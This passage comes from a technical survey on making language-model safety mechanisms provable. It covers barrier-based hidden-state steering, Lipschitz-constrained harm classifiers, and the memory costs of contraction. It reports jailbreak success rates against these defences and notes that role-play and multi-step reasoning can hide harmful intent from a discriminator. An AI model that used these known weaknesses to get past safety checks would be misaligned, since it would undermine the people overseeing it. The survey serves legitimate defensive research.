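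Constraining the hidden states reduced the success rate of attacks from 67–77% to 14–19% across four models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. Four independent judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed closely on a sample of 100 prompts. On 100 ToxicChat prompts, attack success fell from 67% to 23%. Llama-3.2-3B lost two points on MMLU and three on mathematics, and its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 14.8% to 16.4%. Generation also took 52% to 65% longer.

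The paper's refusal rates are less convincing, because the software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". When GPT-2 with the value module was asked how to destroy a historical artifact, it produced "I cannot recommend it enough", then text about preservation resources. This example is marked as a refusal with a risk score of 0.0004. The response is harmless, but it looks more like a broken sentence than a judgement about values.

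### A guaranteed margin in a simplified transformer

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest theorem of the four. An ordinary barrier lets a state come arbitrarily close to the forbidden region, where a small error can push it in. Singh and colleagues want to guarantee a minimum distance from that region.

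Their path also differs from BarrierSteer's, which follows the hidden state from token to token. Here time stands for depth, so the path shows how the tokens' vectors change as they pass through the layers. The mathematical model treats the layers as a continuous flow and leaves out how a real system samples its next word.

The clearance h is the toxicity threshold minus a toxicity score that depends on the last token's vector. The controller can adjust only the first token's vector, which influences the last one through attention. Adjusting the first token's vector therefore changes how fast the clearance rises or falls before it changes the clearance itself, much as braking changes a car's speed before its position.

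To maintain a margin ε, the controller uses a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as h falls toward ε. For ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller limits how fast V can grow. If V stays finite, h can't reach ε. The theorem also gives a floor, because h never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower. With a target of 0.3, a run that starts at 0.2 stays at or above 0.2, and a run that starts at 0.4 stays at or above 0.3.

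The guarantee depends on several conditions, which Singh and colleagues state clearly:

- The starting state must have a clearance above ε, and the clearance must not be falling too fast. Below the target, it must already be rising fast enough. A developer can check this before generation starts, but the theorem doesn't cover prompts that fail the check.
- Adjusting the first token must be able to move the last token in every direction. At any given state, this holds for almost all possible attention weights, but the exceptions can differ from state to state. A developer therefore has to check a particular model over the whole operating region before invoking the guarantee.
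- The toxicity score must be smooth, and its slope must not be zero. The slope is zero where the score is lowest, so the certified region has to leave out the surroundings of the least toxic states.
- The controller must be able to make corrections of any size and update them continuously. The guarantee also ends if the path leaves the certified region.

The first condition matters most for security because an attacker chooses the prompt. The theorem does not cover prompts that start beyond the toxicity threshold, which are the kind that need a defence.

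Singh and colleagues tested the controller on a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs without disturbances, toxicity never crossed the threshold with either their controller or an ordinary barrier. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with their controller and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier, but their controller used about 56 times as much control effort. It also failed to keep the guaranteed margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of runs, which is possible because the simulation updates the control in steps rather than continuously. Under a hostile disturbance of size 0.1, toxicity crossed the threshold in 18% of runs with their controller and 55% with the ordinary barrier.

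The experiment generated no text. Its toxicity score is a simple formula for how far the second point is from a chosen safe direction. The paper therefore makes "no claim about practical LLM safety", and it leaves applying the method to even an old model like GPT-2 for future work.

### When the learned region is wrong

Even if steering kept every hidden state in the learned region, harmful text could still come from states that the region wrongly includes. Suppose the region correctly classifies 91% of harmful requests and 91% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, perfect steering would miss 9 of them and interfere with about 9,000 harmless requests.

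One of SaP's comparison tests suggests that mistakes on harmless requests can be common. Chen, As and Krause used the polytope to reject requests instead of steering the response. On Ministral-8B, this cut MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The polytope apparently excluded a large share of ordinary exam questions. Steering hid this error because the model could usually still answer correctly after a small correction.

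The opposite mistake, including harmful cases in the region, is more likely for unfamiliar requests. When Tran and colleagues retested SaP on behaviours absent from its training data, attacks on Ministral-8B succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the original paper. On Qwen2-1.5B, the success rate was 5.4%, lower than in the original paper. The two papers used somewhat different attacks, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The result for Llama2-7B doesn't depend on comparing the papers. SaP gave that model no protection, with attacks succeeding 6.9% of the time, against 6.1% for the undefended model.

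The adaptive attack on Gemma-2-9B may show the same mistake in BarrierSteer. The attack succeeded 53% of the time at α = 0.01 and 54% at α = 0.2. If the barriers had classified the hidden states in these attacks as unsafe, steering 20 times as strong should have lowered the success rate, as it did on Qwen2-1.5B, where the rate fell from 25% to 5%. Many of the successful attacks on Gemma probably passed through states that the barriers classified as safe. However, the rates varied widely between training runs, so this is weak evidence.

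These tests would miss some errors because Tran and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training responses and to score the final results. If that classifier misses subtly wrong medical advice, for example, the barriers learn to allow it and the test counts it as safe. The value-module study used independent judges, which helps catch this kind of error. That study also reports that its discriminator fails about 10% of the time, particularly when role-play or several steps of reasoning conceal the harmful intent. Attackers can use both deliberately, and an incorrect risk score can steer the model in the wrong direction.

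Singh and colleagues show how to account for the error from replacing a toxicity classifier with a smooth substitute. If the two differ by at most 0.04 everywhere, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of 0.06 on the original. The same subtraction would work for actual harm if someone could prove a limit on the difference between harm and the toxicity score, but no such limit is known for text.

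### What a named region adds

These methods still offer more than a bound on the length of a harm embedding, which doesn't rule out any particular behaviour. A learned region divides hidden states into those the model should avoid and those it may enter, and researchers can compare that division with the text the model writes.

To test whether the learned region is useful, Tran and colleagues also used their barriers only as an alarm that triggered the same correction for every state. Ordinary attacks on Gemma-2-9B then succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the correction, compared with 0% for full BarrierSteer. So the shape of the learned boundary helped to find a good correction as well as to detect when one was needed. The barriers also transferred to some extent, since a barrier trained on a single kind of harm reduced harmful responses across all 14 kinds from 22.8% to 4.7%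 on average.

Specifying the safe region also makes failures easier to diagnose, because developers can record the barrier's value throughout each successful attack. If the value became negative, the region was right but the steering was too weak, and a better controller or a stronger theorem could help. If the value stayed positive while the model wrote harmful text, even a perfect controller would have allowed it, and the developers need better labels or a different boundary.

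## How much accuracy do Lipschitz constraints cost?

Better labels help only if the network trained on them is accurate, and a Lipschitz constraint can reduce its accuracy. A less accurate harm classifier misses more dangerous content or blocks more harmless content, such as recipes.

A Lipschitz constraint can reduce accuracy or certified accuracy in three ways. It may rule out the function the developer needs. It may allow that function but make it hard to find by training. Or training may find a good function, but the proven Lipschitz bound is so loose that most of the correct decisions get no useful certificate.

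### Boundaries and scores

Suppose an unconstrained classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. Dividing its scores by 1,000 gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decision on every input, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*. The constraint alone therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary that an ordinary network can produce, though rescaling leaves the certificates as small as before.

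For two classes, they also prove that a 1-Lipschitz score exists for essentially any boundary. One such score is the signed distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by d changes this distance by at most d, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The size of the score is also the largest possible certificate, because moving the input that far can reach the boundary.

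In one test, a 1-Lipschitz network learned the jagged, almost fractal outline of a Koch snowflake. In another, a 1-Lipschitz network learned to reproduce 99.96% of the randomly assigned labels for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

A boundary depends only on where the score changes sign. If the size of the score also matters, the constraint does rule out some functions, as Béthune and colleagues acknowledge for tasks where the network has to predict a quantity. Suppose two instructions are a distance of 1 apart, and following one does no harm while following the other does 1,000 units. A 1-Lipschitz score can be −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which is enough for a filter that only accepts or rejects instructions. But it can't match both amounts of harm, because the two scores can differ by at most 1. An embedding whose length is supposed to track harm,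 like the one in ESAI, has to represent those amounts.

### Layers that lose slope

Even when a suitable function exists, a network with normalized layers may not be able to compute it. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) shows that ReLU networks with normalized layers cannot compute even the absolute value |x|.

An ordinary ReLU network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1), and the second multiplies the result by the row (1, 1). Both have a spectral norm of √2, so normalization divides each by √2, and the network computes |x|/2, which has half the correct slope.

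Adding more layers can't fix this. The slope of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' slopes, and none of those exceeds 1, so the network can have a slope of 1 only if every layer does. A ReLU that outputs 0 has a slope of 0, so every ReLU that affects the output would have to stay positive. But a ReLU that is always positive passes its input through unchanged, which leaves a linear function. Anil and colleagues found that constrained networks kept most of their ReLUs positive during training and lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

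Anil and colleagues solve this with an activation called MaxMin, which sorts two numbers and outputs the larger one first. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin turns that into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second layer multiplies by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which has norm 1, and outputs |x| with its full slope. MaxMin only reorders numbers, so it doesn't reduce the slope. They prove that norm-constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired.

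Brau and colleagues add that this proof measures distance by the largest entry and does not transfer immediately to the Euclidean distance that most certificates use. ReLU can also work in residual networks, for which Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove the same kind of result in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. For example, the earlier residual layer that computes −|x| keeps the full slope. According to Brau and colleagues, all of these results are for networks that output a single number. The results therefore cover a harm score but not a classifier with a score for each of many classes.

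Spectral normalization can lose slope in the weight matrices too. It turned the earlier matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 into one with entries 1 and 1/3. Ten such layers shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 59,049, so if that coordinate carries the evidence of harm, the final score barely responds to it. Anil and colleagues therefore use matrices that preserve the length of every vector, or as many directions as the matrix's shape allows. They prove that this restriction doesn't stop the network from representing a function whose slope is 1 almost everywhere.

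### What the loss rewards

Even if the right function is available, the training loss can steer the network away from it. Let f be the score and let the label y be 1 or −1. A standard loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\tau y f}\right),$$

where τ is a scaling factor that most software sets to 1. An unconstrained network can make this loss tiny by making its scores huge. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so examples that it already classifies correctly keep pulling on the weights.

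The loss gradient with respect to the score is e^(0.5τ) times as large for an incorrect example with yf = −0.5 as for a correct one with yf = 0.5. For τ = 1 the ratio is only 1.65, so two correct examples, whose gradients push for wider margins, outweigh one mistake. For τ = 20 the ratio is about 22,000, and training concentrates on the mistakes.

Béthune and colleagues show the effect on data in which each class has a large group with 90% of the examples and a small one with 10%. With a low τ, the network treats the small groups as noise. In a harm classifier, the small group might be a rare kind of dangerous request. Béthune and colleagues blame the default τ = 1 for part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with a small network.

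At the other extreme, as τ approaches 0, training maximizes the average certified radius, with the radii of wrong answers counted as negative. They prove that the resulting classifier can be barely better than guessing, even on two classes that don't overlap.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different Lipschitz bounds L, which has the same effect as changing τ. In the table, "certified" means correct with a certificate of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. "Under attack" means still correct after a strong attack of size up to 0.5. The last column gives the margin an image needs for a certificate of 36/255, calculated from the certificate formula.

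| Lipschitz bound L | Correct | Certified | Under attack | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 6.4 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 25.6 |
| None | 93.0% | – | 0.3% | – |

The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on every measure, including robustness. Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 4 gives a network with L = 4 that makes the same decisions. The two settings therefore allow the same decision boundaries, so the 15-point difference in accuracy must come from training. Above L = 4 there is a trade-off, as accuracy keeps rising while certified robust accuracy falls.

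The row for L = 128 also shows how much robustness a certificate can miss. Almost 33% of the images survived the attack of size 0.5, but fewer than 1% had a certificate for changes less than a third as large. The attack may have missed some successful changes, so 33% is an upper limit on true robustness. The certified figure is low because the network is already almost perfectly confident at a margin of 25.6, so widening the margin further would barely reduce the loss.

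### Adjusting the constant during training

LiST chooses L automatically. Chiron and colleagues hold back a tenth of the training data and use it after each pass to check whether the network is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They calculate the number T that the scores must be divided by to correct the confidence, then replace L with L/T. If L is 40 and the network is overconfident with T = 1.25, the next value is 32. If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and L increases.

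On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10. The resulting network was 86.6% accurate, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for an unconstrained network. Its certified robust accuracy at 36/255 is less clear, because the paper reports 34.5% in one table, averaged over three runs, and 25.8% in another.

The method saves a developer from training a separate network for each candidate L. But calibration determines only how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and the radius a safety classifier needs depends on what attackers can change. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated setting may not give the most certified robustness. They can trade ordinary accuracy for robustness by requiring a wider margin during training. One such setting raised certified robust accuracy to 63.1%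 and lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9%, with the confidence still well calibrated.

### Slack at the corners

A certificate can be too small even if the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) traces one cause to the piecewise linear functions that most networks compute. The graph of a network with ReLU or sorting activations consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

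Suppose an input has two coordinates and counts as harmless only if both are negative. The boundary has a right-angled corner at (0, 0). The score max(x, y) is zero exactly on this boundary and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At (0.8, 0.8), the score and the certificate are both 0.8, but the nearest point on the boundary is the corner, about 1.13 away. This gap grows with the dimension. With 100 coordinates, all equal to 0.8, the boundary is 8 away and the certificate is still 0.8.

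Points at a fixed distance from a corner lie on an arc, which a piecewise linear network can only approximate with many straight pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional test, two hidden neurons were enough to draw a boundary at a safe distance from every example, but certifying nearly all the examples took 200 neurons. Networks with fewer neurons sometimes blunted the corner instead, so a loose certificate can also lead to a worse boundary.

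Leino proves that this limit comes from the flat pieces, not from Lipschitz certificates themselves. If the score can curve, the signed distance to any boundary again certifies every point it should. Leino therefore suggests developing curved activation functions.

The calculation of L adds more slack. Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds but require much more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that the computation in the main step grows with the cube of the number of activations. Ten times as many neurons therefore require about a thousand times as much computation.

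Sometimes a certificate is looser so that it can be computed faster. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Its calculation assumes that an attacker can shift the outputs in any combination, up to a total size. If each pixel has a certified radius of 0.1 and the attack has size 0.3, the certificate allows for nine wrong pixels, since 9 × 0.1² = 0.3². There may be no actual change to the image that flips all nine. With this assumption, certifying an image of about a million pixels takes less than a tenth of a second.

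### Larger networks and more data

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) tests how far better engineering and scale can reduce the accuracy lost to Lipschitz constraints. The researchers build a network mostly from operations that preserve distances, so that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's sensitivity by less. The network's weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect their inputs. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions. The researchers prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

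They update the orthogonal matrices directly by small rotations, which takes little enough computation to train a network with two billion parameters. But these updates are approximate, and the training uses low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the bound holds then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, the two-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4% at that radius. No single model was best at both radii, so a developer has to pick a radius before training, and picking the larger one lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

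Neither radius is large. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 1 spread evenly alters each value by about two-thirds of a level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A change of size 36/255 spread the same way alters each value by less than a tenth of a level, but an attacker could instead change a single value by 36 levels.

Earlier Lipschitz networks did worse, though not always by much. At a radius of 1, LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, classified 18.8% of images correctly and certified 14.2%. At a radius of 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead over earlier work, but their comparison includes BRONet, which certified 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt. BRONet has only 86 million parameters, but it was trained on additional computer-generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Unconstrained classifiers have exceeded 90% accuracy on ImageNet,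 so the gap in ordinary accuracy is still more than 30 points.

The CIFAR-10 results show the effects of size and data separately. The table compares LipNeXt with AOL, an older method by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert that works well at large radii. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Correct | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
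| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, making the network four times as large improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified robust accuracy at the largest radius. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training set of the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points. Doubling the network's size then raised it by only 0.9 points, but raised ordinary accuracy by 4.5.

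On this benchmark, larger networks and more data have removed most of the drop in ordinary accuracy. The largest constrained network is close to the 93.0% of Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained network, which was much smaller and was trained without generated images, though Leino notes that unconstrained networks can exceed 95%. Certified robustness is still much lower than ordinary accuracy. The photographs themselves don't seem to make this gap unavoidable, because Leino cites evidence that images from different classes are far enough apart for a perfect classifier to be certified on all of them at the usual radii.

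More data may not close the gap. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, so 20 points would take 16 times as much data if the trend held. They doubt the trend can continue indefinitely. They decline to rank the current methods because the best choice depends on the radius, the architecture and the available computing power.

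LipNeXt also bears on Leino's suggestion. Its activation function, which takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged, is piecewise linear, so progress did not require curved activations. But its final pooling step is curved, and the experiments described here don't separate the effect of that step from that of size.

### Transformers

Lipschitz constraints reduce accuracy far more in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text while keeping the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so they changed the scaling inside attention and limited the size of the token vectors.

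With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Its loss was 5.05 instead of 3.28, which is equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens instead of 27. Matching the baseline required relaxing the limits on the weights until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text. A margin of 10 between the top two tokens would then give a certified radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶³.

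This number is large mainly because of the network's depth. Each layer takes a weighted average of its input and the result of a computation, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in a ten-layer network. This keeps the network's bound at 1 only if the computation is 1-Lipschitz. If the computation's constant is 11, each layer's bound is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, and the bound for ten layers is 2^10 = 1,024. In attention, the constant also depends on how large the vectors can get, and the proven limit on their size can grow from layer to layer.

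The model's true sensitivity may be much lower than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. The constrained models also trained stably without several usual safeguards, such as layer normalization, while the same design diverged without limits on its weights. Stable training is useful in practice, but it doesn't certify any of the model's decisions.

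Small networks did much better. A three-layer transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, also mattered. Of two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one was trained with a standard optimizer and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other was trained with Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update. It had a bound of 15.2 and was more robust to attack. Its training also capped the weights with a method that mainly shrinks the directions a matrix stretches too much. A perfect cap of 1 would turn the matrix with entries 3 and 1 into one with entries 1 and 1, whereas normalization gives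 1 and 1/3.

### A small module or the whole model?

None of these experiments tested a safety module inside a language model, so applying their results to one is an inference. A small classifier that reads a hidden state and decides between "harmful" and "harmless" looks like a favourable case because it needs only a decision boundary, which the constraint still allows. It can also be shallow, so its Lipschitz bound need not become very large. If the classifier loses accuracy, the developer can adjust the loss function, enlarge the module or add training examples without retraining the language model. On current evidence, constraining the whole transformer tightly enough for useful certificates would ruin its performance as a language model.

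The guarantee that loses less accuracy also covers less, since a change in wording can still move the hidden state by an unknown amount. Even a small loss of accuracy matters if it falls on rare kinds of harm, and the experiment with large and small groups suggests it might. A developer can check for this by training the same module with and without the constraint and comparing which harmful requests each version misses.

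Suppose the module receives 100 harmful requests a day, and the constraint lowers the share it catches from 95% to 92%, so it misses three more every day. The constraint reduces the total number of misses only if it also stops more than three attacks a day that would have gotten past the unconstrained module.

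## What do contraction and stability constraints cost in memory and control?

Unlike an image classifier, which handles one input at a time, a safety module that follows a long conversation needs memory. Contraction directly restricts this memory because it makes the effects of past inputs fade, whether those inputs were disturbances or warnings.

### Why a contracting state cannot hold one bit

A latch is the simplest memory device. One input sets it to 1, another resets it to 0, and it keeps its value while the input is "hold". It therefore needs two resting states under "hold". A contracting system has only one resting state under any constant input, so it cannot work as a latch.

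Suppose a system contracts by a factor of λ per step. Set one copy to +1 and another to −1, then send both "hold" at every step. The gap between them starts at 2 and shrinks like any other difference in starting states, until noise or rounding hides it. If the output needs a gap of at least m to tell the two apart, the memory lasts at most

$$\frac{\ln(2/m)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

steps. For m = 0.02, this is about 44 steps at λ = 0.9, 458 at λ = 0.99 and 4,603 at λ = 0.999.

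A latch has to push some states apart. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) analyses a cell that, in its simplest form, updates its state h by the rule h → tanh(ah + u), where u is the input and tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The paper proves that the cell has one stable resting state if a is at most 1. The cell has two if a is above 1 and the input is close enough to zero.

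With a = 2 and no input, the resting states are about +0.96 and −0.96. A single input of 3 moves the cell from −0.96 to 0.80, and it then settles at +0.96. A single input of 1 moves it only to −0.72, and it returns to −0.96, but three inputs of 1 in a row make it settle at +0.96. Near zero, the rule doubles the distance between states, so it doesn't contract there. With a = 0.9 it contracts everywhere, and a state of 0.8 falls below 0.1 within 20 steps.

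In a safety representation, the bit might record a past warning. Suppose a user tells a medical chatbot about a penicillin allergy, which raises a contracting warning state by 1, and then sends 500 messages about other things. At λ = 0.99 per message, at most 0.007 of that increase remains. If the warning were 100 times as strong, it would take only 458 more messages to guarantee that it had faded to the same level. A promise to keep a password secret would fade in the same way.

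A latch would keep the allergy on record, but it would keep a false alarm just as long. It therefore needs a reset, and anyone who can trigger the reset can erase a real warning.

### Stable recurrent networks

Many tasks don't need such long memory. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if its state contracts by a factor of at most λ for every input. They prove that a model using only the last k inputs, which they call feedforward, can closely approximate any such network.

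The proof runs a second copy of the network that starts from zero k steps ago and receives the same inputs since then. If inputs have size at most B and the state has a Lipschitz constant of L with respect to the input, the full network's state has length at most LB/(1 − λ). The two copies therefore started at most that far apart, and the gap has since shrunk by λᵏ. To bring it down to ε, it is enough to use

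$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{LB}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 8 inputs for λ = 0.5, 66 for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. Miller and Hardt also show that gradient descent finds nearly the same weights for the full and shortened models if the step size shrinks quickly enough during training.

Miller and Hardt then measured how stability constraints affected performance on four tasks. They trained ordinary recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs, which have gates that control how much of the old state carries over. All the unconstrained networks violated the stability condition. They retrained the networks with constraints on the weights, without adjusting the other settings. Higher scores are better for slot-filling, which means labelling the words in airline queries, while lower scores are better for the other tasks.

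| Task | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting notes in Bach chorales | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The stability constraint barely hurt the RNNs' performance, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt call this gap "illusory" because, on sequences from the data, the unconstrained LSTMs also contracted over blocks of about 80 to 100 steps, which suggests they weren't using very long memory. But this particular constraint still made the LSTMs' predictions worse. Miller and Hardt acknowledge that it is restrictive and that a weaker condition might reduce the gap.

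Similar scores also don't show that a stable network can remember a warning. As Miller and Hardt point out, the task may not require long-term memory, or the unconstrained network may lack it too. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) later built larger networks from contracting modules and reported the best results among stability-constrained networks on its sequence benchmarks. That comparison shows progress among constrained networks, but it doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces performance.

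### When old inputs keep mattering

*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) calculates the effect on a task that does need long memory. The best forecast gives an input from j steps ago a weight proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. For α = 2, the weight falls to 0.0001 after 100 steps and to 0.000025 after 200. With λ = 0.9, the influence of an old input falls, at its slowest, as 0.9^(j−1) up to a constant factor, which is about 0.00003 after 100 steps but less than a billionth after 200.

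A contracting network can therefore match such a forecast only if λ is close to 1. If the network's sensitivity to its inputs and the output's sensitivity to the state stay within fixed limits, Song proves that an excess forecast error of at most τ requires

$$\ln(1/\lambda) \le C\,\tau^{1/(2\alpha-1)}\,\ln(e/\tau)$$

for some constant C and all small enough τ. For α = 2, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 lowers this limit by roughly a factor of 10, apart from the logarithm. That is like moving from λ = 0.9 to λ = 0.99. As noted earlier, the bound on accumulated disturbances, d/(1 − λ), then becomes ten times as large.

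A bigger network doesn't avoid this. In Song's experiments with λ fixed, the widest linear recurrent model left about 1.1% of the target's variance unexplained when the influence of old inputs faded as a power law, compared with 0.0007% when it faded at the same rate as the model's own memory. Moving λ toward 1 steadily improved this model, but a second type of network stopped improving, so a λ close to 1 is necessary but not sufficient.

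### Tracking a switch

Some memories have to change with each new input. For example, suppose each "toggle" command switches a robot's safety lock between on and off. To determine the current setting, a monitor has to track whether the number of commands so far is odd or even (its parity).

Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba and DeltaNet, which need less computation than transformers on long texts, update their state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term for the new input. The matrix multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number called an eigenvalue. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) shows that, when the matrices at different steps share the same eigenvectors, the product of the eigenvalues from later steps determines how much of an input remains in the state.

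Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a linear RNN cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long sequences if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. When the input is a run of 1s, parity alternates at every step, but the network's state either grows without limit or converges. In both cases, a computer with limited precision eventually can't distinguish odd from even.

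An eigenvalue of −1 solves the problem. The "toggle" input applies h → 1 − h, and every other input leaves h unchanged. Starting from 0, repeated toggles give 1, 0, 1, 0. Changing the eigenvalue to −0.9 makes the toggle rule a contraction, h → 1 − 0.9h. Repeated toggles then converge to about 0.53, so the monitor can no longer track the lock.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting in threes requires a product of the network's matrices to have an eigenvalue that isn't a real number. A rotation by 120 degrees has such eigenvalues, and applying it three times returns the state to its starting point.

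The networks in these experiments were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256. Scores are scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Extending the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] raised Mamba's best parity score from 0 to 1 and DeltaNet's from 0.02 to 1. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba only from 0.10 to 0.24. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the wider range. They were slightly worse at predicting general text during training, but DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics.

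### Not expanding is weaker than contracting

Grazzi and colleagues still limit the norm of each matrix to at most 1, so their networks never increase the distance between two states that receive the same inputs. This non-expansive condition allows a matrix to reflect the state, rotate it or leave it unchanged, all of which preserve information perfectly. Contraction is a stronger condition because it requires distances to shrink at a guaranteed rate.

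But a non-expansive system can preserve errors too, as the rule x → x did earlier. A non-expansive rule on a line cannot repair a bit stored as the fixed points 0 and 1. The rule must send 0.9 to a point within 0.9 of 0 and within 0.1 of 1, and the only such point is 0.9 itself. Every other value between 0 and 1 stays where it is for the same reason, so a memory pushed from 1 to 0.9 never returns to 1. Davydov and Bullo describe a more general version. If distances never grow and trajectories are bounded, a system has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. A latch with exactly two resting states, each of which repairs small errors, must therefore expand distances somewhere, as the tanh cell does near zero.

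### A smoother robot that walks less accurately

In control, the constraint can determine whether a robot is able to walk. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained policies in simulation for TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid robot. Without regularization, the policy worked in simulation, but its rapid torque changes made the real robot vibrate so much that it couldn't walk.

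Spectral normalization reduced the torque change between steps in simulation by two thirds, from 27.4 to 9.3, and barely affected how well the robot followed velocity commands. It also let the real robot walk without visible vibration. The alternatives were to penalize abrupt motion in the reward or to penalize steep gradients in the policy. The gradient penalty used about 19 gigabytes of graphics memory during training, compared with 12 for spectral normalization.

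Tracking on the real robot was worse. The table shows squared velocity error, so lower is better, although Shin and colleagues label it "task return". The last column is the error a robot would have if it stood still, calculated from the commands.

| Command | Motion penalties | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalization | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
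| Turn | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
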